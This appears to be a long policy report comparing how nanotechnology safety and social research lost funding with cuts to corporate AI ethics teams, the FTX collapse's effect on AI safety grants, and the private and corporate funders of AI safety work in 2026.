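Santa Barbara's centre closed without a named successor. In its last months, its research groups published reports that brought together 11 years of findings and made policy recommendations. The university credits the centre with nearly 400 publications and 200 trainees, from undergraduates to postdoctoral researchers. Former trainees went to universities such as MIT and Stanford, policy institutes, government agencies and businesses. The university chose these examples to celebrate the centre, so they do not show how many of the 200 kept studying the social effects of technology. Some of the centre's research had already moved to other subjects, including shale oil and gas extraction.

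By then the wider field had its own institutions, including a journal, *Nanoethics*, and a professional society, as the historian Cyrus Mody noted in Physics Today. The centres' researchers had helped to found the Society for the Study of Nanoscience and Emerging Technologies, which later replaced "nanoscience" in its name with "new", much as the European genome centres had broadened their own names.

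Social research also became harder to track in the federal budget. It had shared a category with education that received $41.9 million in 2012, though much of that was presumably for education, since the social research network had started on less than $3 million a year. In 2014 officials moved social research into "foundational research", a category of more than $500 million a year, citing the initiative's maturity and a greater emphasis on applications. The category totals still showed spending on environmental, health and safety (EHS) research, but readers could no longer use them to tell whether social research was growing or disappearing.

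### The rise and fall of safety spending

The figures in the table are in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation. Those for 2007 to 2015 come from the Congressional Research Service. The later ones come from the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026), an annual report by the White House body that coordinates federal science policy.

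| Fiscal year | Category | Safety spending | Whole NNI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | EHS | 48.3 | 1,424.1 | 3.4% |
| 2010 | EHS | 90.2 | 1,912.8 | 4.7% |
| 2012 | EHS | 109.9 | 1,857.3 | 5.9% |
| 2013 | EHS | 115.1 | 1,550.2 | 7.4% |
| 2015 (estimate) | EHS | 98.9 | 1,487.8 | 6.6% |
| 2024 | Responsible development | 53.9 | 2,248.3 | 2.4% |
| 2025 (estimate) | Responsible development | 49.1 | 2,122.4 | 2.3% |
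| 2026 (request) | Responsible development | 15.5 | 1,449.1 | 1.1% |

When nanotechnology funding first fell, between 2010 and 2013, the NNI's total dropped by 19% but its spending on safety research rose by 28%. Most of the drop came in 2013, when the Defense Department's reported spending on nanotechnology fell by $256 million. That department did little of the safety research, so its cuts increased safety's share of the total without taking much money from toxicologists.

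Safety research lost funding later, and a shortage of money for nanotechnology had little to do with it. Between 2015 and 2024, the NNI's total funding rose by about half, but its safety funding fell by 45%. In 2024, safety funding was 53% below its 2013 peak, or about 65% below after adjusting for inflation.

Part of the drop could come from the change of category. "Responsible development" covers ethical and social questions and research conduct as well as safety, so it should be larger than the old EHS category, but agencies may report some safety work elsewhere. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, counts work that helps it judge safety under basic research and applications. As a rough check, the two categories that cover safety, social research and education received a combined $151.8 million in 2012 and $80.5 million in 2024, a fall of 47%. Relabelling alone is therefore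 unlikely to explain the drop.

The earlier figures may also be too high. In 2009 the National Research Council reviewed the government's safety research strategy and found that agencies were spending far less on nanotechnology's risks than the government had claimed. If the agencies later applied a stricter definition of safety research, the real decline was smaller than the table suggests.

The budget request for 2026, made in May 2025, would have cut safety research much more than the rest of the NNI. The administration requested 32% less for the NNI than in 2025, but 68% less for responsible development. NIH, the NSF, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the FDA would have shared the remaining $15.5 million. The request does not show what Congress later provided.

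### What the safety researchers had to find out

Nanotechnology safety research takes a long time because there are so many materials. Kessler (2011), in *Engineered Nanoparticles in Consumer Products*, cites an estimate of 50,000 possible variants of carbon nanotubes alone. By another estimate, testing the nanomaterials already on sale with conventional animal studies could take more than 50 years and cost over $1 billion. Even one product can vary between batches. Maynard's team found that, when shaken, one batch of a company's nanotubes released dense particles and another released loose tangles, which would probably behave differently in the lungs.

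The safety research still produced useful answers. Several studies found that very little of the nanomaterial in sunscreen gets through healthy skin. But carbon nanotubes caused effects very like those of asbestos when researchers put them into the windpipes or abdomens of animals. By 2011 scientists had not definitively linked any human illness to engineered nanomaterials, but they knew little about long-term exposure.

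The government also used fixed-term university centres for safety research. The NSF and the EPA set up two Centers for Environmental Implications of Nanotechnology, which the Congressional Research Service listed among the NNI's research centres in 2015. A later centre, the Center for Sustainable Nanotechnology, had NSF support until the end of 2025. But there was more safety work outside these centres.

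American researchers have kept up their links with Europe through seven joint groups on nanomaterial safety, each with one American and one European chair. The groups run online seminars, write papers together and hold a yearly workshop, usually alternating between the United States and Europe. When the National Science and Technology Council published its supplement in April 2026, the most recent workshop was the one in Switzerland in October 2024, so the groups appear to have missed a year. The research gained a further purpose in 2014, when a committee of the European Parliament voted for a moratorium on nanomaterials in food, on the principle that regulators should not wait for proof of harm.

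Old data stay useful only if someone maintains them. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies built a public inventory of more than 1,000 consumer products whose makers advertised nanomaterials, and used it to spot the spread of antibacterial silver particles in clothing and food containers. The Pew Charitable Trusts funded the inventory. When that money ran out, the project stopped adding products in August 2009, and by March 2011 it had not persuaded another institution to take over. By contrast, federal agencies have been working to make the EPA's database of its own published nanomaterial studies public and connect it to other collections, with student interns helping to build and test the software.

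### From engineered nanomaterials to plastic fragments

By 2025 much of the safety work concerned microplastics and nanoplastics, tiny fragments that break off bottles, packaging and other plastic goods. They pose many of the same problems for toxicologists as engineered nanomaterials, because researchers have to find very small particles in soil, water or tissue and work out whether they do harm.

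Researchers could adapt existing equipment and methods. Scientists at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the federal worker-safety institute, had developed a way to separate individual carbon nanotubes and examine them under an electron microscope. They modified the method to identify plastic particles from human brain, kidney and liver tissue. Atomic force microscopy, which scans a surface with a fine probe, was common in nanomaterial safety studies. Other laboratories have combined it with further techniques to measure how stiff nanoplastics are.

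The new field of plastic particle research has some of the weaknesses of early nanotechnology safety research. Two federal health agencies searched for evidence on how people come into contact with plastic particles in fresh water. They started with more than 6,000 papers, assessed the quality of 253 and took data from 105. The studies collected and measured particles in so many different ways that the agencies called for standard methods before anyone could rely on the results.

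Similar work now covers fumes from 3D printers and smoke from wildfires. The public worries about these accidental particles, and the National Science and Technology Council describes them as an area of emphasis for 2025 and 2026. The council also connects the plastics research to the Trump administration's "Make America Healthy Again" agenda.

This change makes the budget figures harder to interpret. If a growing part of the $49.1 million for 2025 went to plastics, smoke and printers, less was left for the engineered materials that the NNI was promoting. Some work on those materials continues, such as a study that an NIH institute still planned to finish on whether long-term exposure to a type of carbon nanotube causes cancer. But researchers now apply the knowledge from nanotechnology safety research mainly to other hazards, such as plastics and smoke.

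### The NIOSH layoffs

NIOSH studies workplace hazards and advises on how to control them. Its Nanotechnology Research Center had measured fumes from large 3D printers with the Army Corps of Engineers and tested the toxicity of clay nanoparticles. It had also worked out a provisional exposure range for graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, to protect workers until there was a formal limit. NIOSH's spending on nanotechnology was unusually steady, at $8.5 million in 2010, $11 million in 2014 and $10.5 million in 2024, when it made up about a fifth of all responsible development spending.

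The institute was also central to coordinating this work across agencies. According to the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2025 Budget* (2024), Jay Vietas of NIOSH was one of three co-chairs of the committee that runs the NNI, and John Howard of NIOSH co-chaired its working group on environmental and health effects.

In April 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services sent layoff notices to NIOSH staff. A month later the administration requested no money for the institute's nanotechnology work in 2026. The department revoked the notices in January 2026.

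The clearest loss is in coordination. The April 2026 list of committee leaders has two co-chairs, one from the White House science office and one from the Department of Energy, and none from NIOSH. Previously, a worker safety researcher had helped lead the initiative. The layoffs may not be the only reason, since the White House co-chair had also changed, but NIOSH still had no co-chair three months after the reversal.

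The effect on research is harder to measure. The April 2026 supplement describes several finished NIOSH studies but no specific plans for new ones. Its section on future safety work mentions the institute only among agencies that "have been contributing". The supplement still lists zero for NIOSH in 2026, but that figure is the original request, made before the layoffs were reversed, and does not show what the institute received afterwards. The $8 million for 2025 is based on what Congress had approved, not on what NIOSH spent. Revoking a layoff notice also does not bring back a scientist who has already taken another job, and the supplement does not include a count of those who left.

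### Why safety research lasted longer

One explanation is that safety research continued because regulators need toxicology to do their work. The FDA offers some support for this. Its nanotechnology spending rose from just under $8 million a year to between $11 million and $12 million for 2024 to 2026. The National Science and Technology Council attributes the rise to the growing number of medical products using nanotechnology that companies submit for review. But the agency had spent $16.1 million in 2013, so this was only a partial recovery. The EPA is strong evidence against the explanation. Its nanotechnology spending fell from $17.7 million in 2010 to $4.3 million in 2024, even though it still had to apply American laws on toxic chemicals and pesticides to nanomaterials.

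Companies also had a use for the safety results. In 2010 the president's science advisers warned that uncertainty about regulation was holding businesses back and that some industries avoided nanotechnology for fear of losing customers. A toxicity test can help with both problems. The Santa Barbara centre found that people cared about whether the benefits were distributed fairly. This could matter just as much to a product's success, but no regulator requires a company to show that its product is fair.

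Permanent laboratories probably mattered more than either. NIOSH, the FDA and NIH had staff and equipment for testing harmful substances before nanotechnology became fashionable, and their scientists did not have to win a new centre grant every five years. The Arizona and Santa Barbara centres existed because of the nanotechnology boom, and there was no federal institute for the social study of technology where their researchers could continue. A permanent institution is useful but not sufficient. NIOSH's spending held steady between 2010 and 2024. The EPA is also permanent, but its managers could turn to other work, and its spending fell by three quarters over the same period.

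Safety researchers and social scientists both benefited from being able to change subject, but safety researchers could do so without leaving the NNI. Nanoplastic particles are small enough that studying them counts as nanotechnology research, so a toxicologist who moved from nanotubes to plastics stayed within the same budget category. A social scientist who moved from nanotechnology to shale gas had to find another funder. Some social research did stay in the initiative. The Department of Agriculture has paid for a study of how people judge the risks and benefits of nanotechnology and genetic engineering in food, and the NSF still includes social effects in its safety programme.

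The difference in budgets also mattered. In 2007, agencies spent about 17 times as much on safety research as the NSF spent each year on its whole social research network. Safety research could lose half its money and still continue at several agencies. The social research network had one main funder and two main centres, whose grants ended in the same month.

The NIOSH layoffs show the weakness of relying on permanent laboratories. One decision by NIOSH's parent department put its whole nanotechnology centre at risk, and the scientists had no end date to plan around. The Arizona researchers, by contrast, knew when their grant would end and had a new school in place before it did.

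## AI ethics teams and safety grants in the contraction of 2022 and 2023

Technology companies laid off more than 300,000 people between the start of 2022 and March 2023, according to Fortune (2023). Those laid off included members of several teams that studied how the companies' own AI products might do harm. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt, and a fund that had quickly become a major donor to AI safety research collapsed with it. Corporate ethics teams and grant-funded safety researchers lost funding in the same winter for reasons that began outside AI.

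The company teams had no guaranteed funding. Like the nanotechnology centres, they were created in response to public attention, in their case worry about social media. Duffy's CNN report *‘It’s an especially bad time’* traces them to the US presidential election of 2016, after which companies facing scrutiny over their influence on voters hired specialists in misinformation, extremism and, in some cases, ethical AI.

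### What happened to the teams

Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022. Margaret Stewart, a vice president, had set it up in 2018 to help product teams spot possible harms. It had about two dozen engineers, ethicists and other staff, according to Fortune (2022). Meta reassigned most of them but did not guarantee everyone a job. Two months later, the company carried out its first mass layoff, cutting 13% of its workforce.

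The best-documented case is Microsoft's Ethics and Society team, whose engineers, designers and philosophers turned the company's general AI principles into advice for people designing products. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* reports that the team had roughly 30 members in 2020 and about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. Platformer obtained a recording of the meeting at which John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, explained the change. He said the company's leaders wanted to get OpenAI's latest models to customers "at a very high speed", and that much of the team would move elsewhere because of that pressure. When an employee asked him to reconsider, he refused but said the team would not disappear. On 6 March 2023 the remaining members learned on a video call that Microsoft was closing the team.

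Twitter's ethical AI team had 18 members when Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022. It had fixed an image-cropping algorithm that appeared to favour white faces, and had offered prizes to outsiders who could find bias in Twitter's systems. Gizmodo reported that the team was among the first cut when layoffs began in November. All but one of its members lost their jobs, according to a Washington Post article that Prasashan republished. Twitter did not respond when reporters asked why. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led the team, suspected that cost was not the only reason. In a Wired interview excerpted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2023), she complained that people mistook the scientific work of ethics teams for part of a "woke liberal agenda".

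Amazon's streaming platform Twitch laid off the handful of people on its responsible AI team in March 2023. Snap dismissed one of its few full-time specialists in machine-learning fairness, which derailed a new working group on the subject. Google laid off some staff who oversaw AI ethics but would not say how many, according to Creatori di Futuro's *Big tech companies cut AI ethics staff, raising safety concerns*, a repost of a Financial Times article.

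Meta's separate Responsible AI team lasted longer. According to Benzinga's *Meta's Bold AI Push Comes At Significant Cost*, which summarizes reporting by Insider, the team started with 30 people in 2020, grew to nearly 40 and then shrank to an estimated 25. Meta broke it up in November 2023. Most of its staff moved to the company's new generative AI team, Reuters reported, citing The Information.

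| Team | Earlier size | Outcome | Job cuts across the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Responsible Innovation | About 20 to 24 | Disbanded September 2022, most staff reassigned | 13% in November 2022 |
| Microsoft, Ethics and Society | About 30 in 2020 | About 7 in October 2022, none after March 2023 | 10,000 jobs, under 5% |
| Twitter, ethical AI | 18 | 1 left after November 2022 | About half at first, later three-quarters |
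| Twitch, responsible AI | A handful | None after March 2023 | 400 of 2,500 jobs, or 16% |
| Meta, Responsible AI | Nearly 40 at its largest | About 25 in 2023, split up that November | 13% in 2022, then a further 10,000 jobs |

Some of the best-known people found positions outside the large companies. Chowdhury became a fellow at Harvard. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell had led Google's ethical AI team until the company forced them out in 2020 and 2021. Gebru went to a new non-profit and Mitchell to the AI company Hugging Face. Their dispute with Google was over research critical of large language models, and the company was not short of money at the time. The Financial Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* reported that Chloé Bakalar, formerly Meta's chief ethicist, became OpenAI's head of ethics in August 2025 and left within a year. These careers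 are a poor guide to what happened to less prominent colleagues.

Some of the knowledge survived because the researchers had published it. Microsoft's team, for example, had put its toolkit online, including a role-playing game in which designers imagined how a product might hurt people.

### Whether companies cut ethics staff more deeply

At Twitch and Twitter, the ethics teams fared worse than the rest of the workforce. Triveni Gandhi, who led responsible AI work at the software company Dataiku, told VentureBeat that "of course" Twitter's ethics team was the first to go, given what the company's new leaders had said about ethics and trust.

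However, comparing job cuts on one team with cuts across a whole company can be misleading. A company that wants to shed 5% of its jobs usually closes some teams and leaves others alone, and a team of seven is easy to close. Microsoft also eliminated whole teams working on virtual and mixed reality, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *AI Ethics Team Gutted at Microsoft* (2023). VentureBeat reported that Meta's 13% cut removed a 50-person machine-learning research team. Journalists were also more likely to write about an ethics team that closed than about one that kept its staff.

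A better test would compare the share of all AI ethics staff who lost their jobs with the share of all employees who did. Only Microsoft published enough figures for an estimate. *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023) reported that nearly 350 people at Microsoft were working on responsible AI in May 2023, 129 of them full-time, after the last seven members of Ethics and Society had gone. Seven jobs would be about 2% of the larger group, or 5% of the full-time staff, compared with a company-wide cut of just under 5%. Microsoft may have lost other responsible AI staff in the same layoffs, so the true share could be higher. On these figures, the company did not single out ethics staff, although it eliminated the team that had worked most directly with designers.

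The Financial Times put the number of people who lost ethics jobs in the dozens, out of tens of thousands of layoffs. But companies had so few of these specialists that even one dismissal could disrupt a company's plans, as it did at Snap. Snap said it was still investing in employees who worked to make its products, including AI, safe and responsible.

### The claim that product teams had taken over

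Several companies replied that they had spread the work among their product teams rather than abandoned it. Montgomery told his staff that their team was "evolving", with more of its effort going into product teams. Twitch made every team working on AI products accountable for bias, according to a person familiar with the decision. Neowin's *Microsoft goes into more detail on how it plans to regulate* quotes Microsoft as saying it closed Ethics and Society because of what it had learned about which structures were most effective for getting responsible AI practices adopted.

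A reasonable argument for having ethicists work beside engineers is that they hear about a design while it can still change. Social scientists were placed in genomics and nanotechnology laboratories for the same reason. Chowdhury saw possible benefits if Microsoft and Meta were serious about it. Kashyap Kompella, an industry analyst, said in TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team* that moving ethics staff closer to engineers made sense, but that companies still needed a separate group to oversee risk and legal compliance.

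Microsoft has the most evidence that it kept up its responsible AI work. It kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets company-wide rules, and put a senior leader in charge of responsible AI in each main business group. Microsoft reported in its first AI transparency report that its responsible AI community grew from 350 people to more than 400 in the second half of 2023. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024) adds that more than half of them worked on responsible AI full-time, which means over 200 full-time staff, compared with 129 in May 2023.

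Some of the growth came from giving existing employees new duties, and almost half of the 400 still had other work. *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024), by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, converted the total into roughly 300 full-time posts, at most 4% of Microsoft's AI workforce. That share of staff is close to the 5% of funding that American genome research reserves for ethics, although the two aren't directly comparable and neither measures whether the work changed any products.

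Former members of Ethics and Society doubted that product teams could manage without them. One told Platformer that designers would read the rules from the Office of Responsible AI and say they didn't know how to apply them. In a 2022 memo, the team had warned that Bing Image Creator, which generates images from text, could copy living artists' styles so closely that its images were almost indistinguishable from the originals. It suggested blocking artists' names in prompts. Employees said Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without doing so, while the company said it had modified the tool to address the memo's concerns. If the employees are right, having a dedicated team did not ensure that its recommendations were followed.

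A former member of Twitch's responsible AI team told the Washington Post that the company had moved other employees who worked on bias to different subjects. If a company makes everyone accountable for a problem but reassigns the people who understand it, it has probably reduced its work on that problem.

The evidence from Meta is mixed. CNET's *Meta Disbands Team Studying Potential Negative Impacts of Facebook, Instagram* reports a company spokesman's statement that most of the Responsible Innovation staff would do similar work elsewhere in Meta. The Responsible AI team later released more than 20 documents explaining how Facebook and Instagram choose what to show people. By then, though, the team had moved towards legal compliance, which one insider described as making sure Meta did not "break any laws or get sued again". Jerome Pesenti, who had run Meta's AI group, considered that change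 reasonable, but it would still have left less room for questions about lawful products that might do harm.

### What ethics staff and product managers told researchers

Interview studies describe in more detail how responsibility works inside technology companies, although they do not name the companies. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, mostly ethics staff, for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. They found that product managers controlled the time and money needed to fix a problem, and that ethics staff had little authority and relied on persuasion and personal relationships.

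Reorganisations broke those relationships. One intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out what colleagues had already tried. This is a serious problem for the companies' defence, because reassigned staff kept their salaries but may have lost the contacts that made them effective.

Ali and colleagues also spoke to a director at a large company who had never consulted its fairness team. He said that each product team had its own standards and that ethical problems "rarely surface". Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. One director is little evidence about an industry, but his answer shows how a company can spread responsibility for ethics across teams on paper while its managers see no problem to deal with.

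Between February and July 2023, during the layoffs, Archana Ahlawat interviewed 26 people who worked, or had recently worked, on AI ethics at eight companies. Several lost their jobs before or after the interviews. The resulting study, *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024), found that ethics staff could usually measure a problem but had much less power to make anyone fix it. Before one major launch, managers told an applied scientist that the product would ship in three months and that "it doesn't matter what you find".

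Tighter budgets weakened the ethics staff who remained. Some product teams stopped cooperating with them after coming under pressure to release products. One company laid off a senior full-time ethics employee, and a volunteer informally took on part of the work. A headcount would show one lost job but not the drop in expertise or hours.

The same study describes what it takes for spreading responsibility to work. At companies with mature programmes, product teams had to pass an ethics review before release, much like the reviews for privacy and security, and document how their systems performed. Some ethics teams had built fairness measurements into the testing software that engineers across the company already used. Those tools could outlast the team that made them, but someone still has to update them for new products, and product teams don't have to act on the results unless a senior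 manager insists.

*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2025) later looked at the people who would have to take over the work of ethics teams. It surveyed 303 people in product management roles and interviewed 25 product managers about generative AI. Of those surveyed, 77% said that they or their team struggled with a lack of clarity about what responsibility meant. Some interviewees, usually at larger companies, assumed that other teams were dealing with it. One said he trusted that colleagues had already approved the tool he was using.

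About 80% of those surveyed had taken at least one step towards responsible use, but they favoured the easier ones. Some 47% had considered and protected data privacy, while 25% had audited an AI tool and 14% had done adversarial testing, deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. The odds that a respondent had taken any given step were roughly two to four times higher where leaders were committed to responsible AI.

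Only a fifth of the respondents worked in information technology, and there was no earlier survey for comparison. The results therefore show what tends to happen when everyone shares responsibility, but they don't show what changed at Microsoft or Meta. Together with the two interview studies, they suggest that product teams can do some of the work if senior managers require it and specialists help them. Microsoft kept at least part of that structure, but there is no good evidence that Twitch or Twitter did.

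### The collapse of FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, supported effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money. In February 2022 his foundation launched the Future Fund to improve humanity's long-term prospects, with AI and pandemics among its main concerns. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million that year and possibly as much as $1 billion. By the end of June it had reported $132 million in grants and investments, and by September it had committed more than $160 million. Only part of this money was for AI safety, and the fund had not paid out all of it.

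The FTX Future Fund had no endowment and depended on the fortunes that Bankman-Fried and his colleagues had made in cryptocurrency. Those fortunes disappeared within days in November 2022, when customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November, warning that it would probably be unable to honour many of its grants, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. The collapse was much faster than the end of the US Department of Energy's genome ethics programme, which the department had phased out over two years.

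Researchers who had already received grants also risked having to repay them, even if their organisation had spent the money on salaries. American bankruptcy law allows those managing a failed company to recover certain payments made before the collapse, including gifts made while the company was insolvent.

The Alignment Research Center, a California non-profit that studies how to keep advanced AI under control, decided to return a $1.25 million grant because it thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors. The Center for AI Safety received $6.5 million from FTX between May and September 2022, and in 2023 FTX's bankruptcy managers went to court for records of how it had used the money. Effective Ventures, a pair of charities that housed several effective altruist organisations, agreed to repay about $26.8 million, everything it received from FTX in 2022. It later decided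 to turn its projects into independent organisations and close.

Other donors offered emergency help. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, invited applications from people whose FTX grants had gone unpaid or might have to be returned. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, funded mainly by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, offered a faster way to get its grants. But Open Philanthropy had less to spend than a year earlier, because most of its money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Meta's shares lost more than 60% of their value in 2022. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in its long-term programmes, including AI safety, until January 2023 and then applied a stricter standard. Moskovitz and FTX's Sam Bankman-Fried, both major donors to AI safety, had made their money in technology, and their fortunes fell in the same year.

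The Future Fund closed, but several organisations it had supported continued. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a widely reported statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, signed by the heads of leading AI companies. Later that year the Alignment Research Center's model-testing group became a separate organisation, METR. Both had found other supporters. An individual researcher living on a single one-year grant was much less protected from the loss of a funder, and there would be little public record if they moved to another field.

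### A shortage of money during an AI boom

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy. Investors and companies then invested heavily in AI while the rest of the technology industry was still cutting jobs. FTX's stake in the AI company Anthropic, bought for $500 million in 2022, rose in value, and the managers of the bankruptcy sold it in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, which helped to repay customers.

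The AI boom makes the corporate layoffs hard to interpret, because it was partly why some teams lost their places. Cost-cutting plausibly explains the losses at Twitch and Snap, where ethics jobs were cut in wider layoffs. At Microsoft, Montgomery blamed the rush to release OpenAI's models, and most of the team had moved before ChatGPT existed. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team as it diverted resources to generative AI. Current and former employees of Google and Facebook told the Washington Post that companies that had once taken time to answer internal questions about social harm were now hurrying to keep up with competitors.

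A fall in AI funding would put ethics teams under different pressures from those of 2022 and 2023. Companies would have less money for the teams but might have less reason to rush products out. The FTX collapse is also a poor test of the effects of such a fall, because safety researchers lost a donor just as their subject was becoming more prominent, which helped them find new donors.

Some of the new money came from governments and AI companies. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models, whose initial aims were to build up the country's AI industry and make the technology safe. By November the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute. OpenAI told the Washington Post in March 2023 that it was expanding its policy research, alignment, and trust and safety teams, and in December it offered $10 million in grants for outside research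 on controlling AI systems more capable than people.

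## Who pays for AI safety work in 2026, and what each payer depends on

AI companies, private donors and governments all pay for AI safety work in 2026, and they could cut their spending for different reasons. A donor whose wealth is in technology shares has less to give after a crash. A company can close a team to save money or because its managers have changed their plans. A new government can change the purpose of a government institute. Donors publish the most about their spending and companies the least.

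### Thirteen private funders

The most complete overview of private giving is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the grant-making platform last updated on 1 November. Many of its numbers are best guesses. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and staff counts are full-time equivalents working on AI safety grants.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
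| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | 75 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 3 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | 18 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | 11 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | 12 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | 10 |
| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 138 | 11 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 | 140 |

Giving would more than triple in a year on these figures, but the real increase is probably smaller because two of the funders have no figure for 2025 and some money is counted twice. For example, Coefficient gives to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes small grants of its own.

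Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, still gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its $1 billion for 2026 covers all catastrophic risks, including pandemics. By mid-October its public database listed about $287 million in 2026 grants from the two funds that Manifund counts. Manifund also found large grants missing from the database, including $160 million to an organisation called Resolution and more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. These sums total about $517 million, so Coefficient's spending on AI safety could be well below $1 billion.

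The estimate for the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, is even less certain. In June the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which covers biological and computer security, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. By November it had not published a list of recipients. Longview advises wealthy donors, so its total depends on whether they take its advice. An earlier version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* forecast that Longview would direct $350 million in 2026, and the current one forecasts $200 million. Longview has since taken down the page where it gave the $200 million target.

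The list also overstates how many people make the decisions. Moskovitz provided $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and Jaan Tallinn provided the rest. Both men also back Lightcone Commons, one of the seven smaller funders.

Some funds shrank or closed while total funding was rising. The Long-Term Future Fund, which specialised in small grants to individuals and new projects, gave $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025. It closed in August 2026, and a successor with about $1 million in seed money took its place. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, set up a safety fund of more than $10 million in 2023. The forum has announced no new recipients in 2026 and appears to be winding the fund down, although its members could easily have afforded to refill it.

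### Fortunes in AI shares

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in November 2026. Its October filing listed about 240 million shares for each of its seven co-founders, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Each co-founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which together comes to about 1.34 billion shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price of $83.

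The value of the pledge changes a great deal from day to day. The shares closed at just over $97 on 19 November (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*) and at $88.91 the next day (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). That drop reduced the value of the pledged shares by about $11 billion, roughly six times what all the funders on Manifund's list expect to give in 2026.

Very little of this money has reached a safety researcher, and nobody knows how much will. The co-founders' headline pledge sets aside no share for AI safety. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that charities in fields from global health to animal welfare are preparing to ask for some of the money. Many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees, who may also become large donors, cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Benjamin Soskis,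 a historian of philanthropy, expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier ones did, but he thinks few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. They were worth $70 billion at the offer price. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises 50% above a baseline. If the share price rose by half and the board approved the full addition, the fund would own 7% of the company and its value would slightly more than double. If the price fell by half, the fund would lose half its value. The fund therefore grows fastest in a boom, when other donors also have the most to give.

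Anthropic's public benefit fund is not meant mainly for safety research, which the company keeps in-house because it has commercial as well as public value. Anthropic's main example of what the fund might pay for is help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts. The fund, the co-founders' pledges and a programme that matches employees' gifts of shares together bring the portion of Anthropic promised to the "public good" to roughly 20%, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026).

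The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is just as concentrated. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) values the foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI at about $130 billion, which implies a company value of $500 billion. That looks out of date, because Ruwitch (2026) reported for NPR that OpenAI put its own value at $852 billion in March. At that value, the stake would be worth about $222 billion if new investors had not diluted it. The foundation's expected safety grants for 2026 come to about 0.1% of that, so a crash would not force it to cut them. The foundation can also appoint OpenAI's board, so researchers who take its money may be studying a company that their funder controls.

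Coefficient has tried to avoid that kind of conflict. In October 2026 it announced that when it invests in AI and biosecurity companies, it will by default donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in the policies its grantees recommend. Moskovitz and Tuna were early investors in Anthropic, and a spokesperson told The New York Times that they moved that stake into a non-profit in 2025. These steps protect Coefficient's independence more than its income. Much of the couple's fortune came from Facebook, now Meta, which is spending heavily on AI, so a fall in AI shares could limit Coefficient's giving, as the fall in Meta's shares did in 2022.

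### What happens when the largest funder leaves

A funder can also leave a field while it still has plenty of money. The MacArthur Foundation, an American charity with an endowment of several billion dollars, was for years the largest private funder of work on nuclear security, including research on arms control and on keeping bomb-making material out of the wrong hands. In 2021 it announced that it would make its last grants for this work in 2023. An outside evaluation had cast doubt on whether its programme could reach its main goal of ending the production of such material and eliminating the stockpiles.

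By common estimates, private funding for the field fell from about $50 million a year to about $30 million. Russia invaded Ukraine while MacArthur was winding down its grants, so nuclear war became a more pressing subject as funding to study it shrank. MacArthur gave about two years' notice and made final grants to ease the transition, but no other foundation was large enough to replace it.

AI safety depends heavily on Coefficient, which provided 72% of the giving on Manifund's list in 2025 and is forecast to provide 54% in 2026. The falling share is a good sign, but much of the decline depends on uncertain forecasts for the OpenAI Foundation and Longview.

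Individual organisations can be more exposed than the field as a whole. Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress, received $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. Coefficient had given it another $11.9 million since March 2025. The October grant protects Epoch for a while, as a fixed-term centre's grant does, but would be hard to replace.

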